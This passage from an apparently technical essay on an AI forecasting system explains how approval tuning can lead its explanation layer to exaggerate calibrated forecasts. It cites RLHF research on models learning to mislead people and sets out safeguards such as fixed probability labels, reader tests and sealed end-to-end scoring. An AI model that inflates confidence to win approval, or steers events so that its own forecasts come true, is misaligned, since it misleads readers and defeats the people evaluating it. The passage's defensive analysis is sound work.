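The developer can prevent both problems by keeping every resolved statement regardless of its rating and labeling any record that repeats an earlier forecast. It also helps to train a second copy of the next predictor without user data and compare the two copies' forecasts on unresolved statements. New evidence can legitimately cause differences, so someone has to trace the large ones to their source. Ratings can still guide the choice between explanation layers, as long as the predictor and its inputs stay the same throughout the comparison.

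### Turning 0.55 into "very likely"

Tuning on human approval can also affect how a forecast is reported after the predictor has finished it. For example, the predictor might give drug X a 0.55 probability of regulatory approval, and the explanation layer might then write that the drug is "very likely" to be approved. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves that phrase for probabilities of at least 90%, while the US intelligence community's standard uses it for 80% to 95%. A reader could reasonably infer a probability of 0.90.

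If the true probability is 0.55, the system can log a well-calibrated forecast of 0.55 while its reader comes away believing 0.90. The reader's expected Brier score would then be 0.37, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by ignoring the system and assuming a 50% chance.

Reward models tend to score confident wording higher, so approval tuning can reward the explanation layer for exaggerating. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF made a model's answers more convincing without making the model better at its tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long passages and by 18% on programming problems. The models produced both the answers and the wording, so the study doesn't measure how far an explanation can distort a fixed forecast.

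The Scaffold should therefore insert the number, so that the explanation layer can't change or omit it. It can also take any verbal label from a fixed table, where 0.55 might become "slightly more likely than not". The rest of the text can still mislead. An explanation that describes two successful trials at length and leaves out the liver question may make a 55% chance sound almost certain.

To measure this, the developer can remove the number and the label, show the explanation to readers who haven't seen the forecast, and ask them what probability it suggests. The developer can then train the explanation layer with a penalty on the squared difference between the readers' estimates and the forecast. As with a stated forecast trained on both ratings and the Brier score, the penalty reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. With the same slight preference for confidence as in the earlier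 example, readers' estimates end up 10 points too high, or 2 points too high if the penalty counts five times as much. The developer should therefore keep testing the finished explanations on new readers.

### Scoring from the question to the reader's belief

Each of these safeguards protects one step. To test whether the whole system informs people accurately, the developer has to start with the user's original question and measure what a reader believes after seeing the reply.

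The test needs real questions that will resolve within a reasonable time. For each one, independent judges who have not seen the system's exact statement write down what would count as "yes". The system then produces its full reply, and readers who see only the question and the reply give their own probability. Once the outcomes are known, the developer scores every stage.

Suppose the query-interpretation layer has made a group of questions easier, and the explanation layer has exaggerated the answers:

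| What is scored | Probability | Came true | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's forecast of the exact statement | 0.70 | 70% | 0.21 |
| The same forecast, applied to the user's question | 0.70 | 55% | 0.27 |
| Reader's belief about the user's question | 0.90 | 55% | 0.37 |

A test of the predictor alone would cover only the first row and show no problem. The second row shows the effect of substituting the question, and the third shows the effect of the wording. With 100 independent questions, the standard error of the 55% is about 5 points, so a test of that size would probably detect the 15-point gap in the second row.

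The developer needs all three rows because errors can cancel. If the predictor is overconfident and the explanation layer understates the predictor's confidence, readers might still end up with roughly the right belief. Improving only one of the two would then make that belief less accurate.

This kind of scoring seems to conflict with LawZero's ban on choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment. The ban exists because released forecasts can influence events, so selection would favour predictors that steer the world towards outcomes they can predict. The developer can avoid this problem by sealing the test replies. The readers work in isolation and nobody else sees the replies until the questions resolve, so the forecasts have almost no opportunity to affect the outcomes. Scores from released forecasts can still prompt an investigation, as long as nobody uses them to pick the next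 predictor.

The test can't score forecasts about 2035 until 2035. Until then, the developer can still run its final stage, which compares readers' beliefs with the forecast, and can check that the exact statement matches the question. To assess the forecast itself, the developer has to rely on coherence checks and on records showing that ratings didn't affect the choice of predictor, its data or its intermediate statements.
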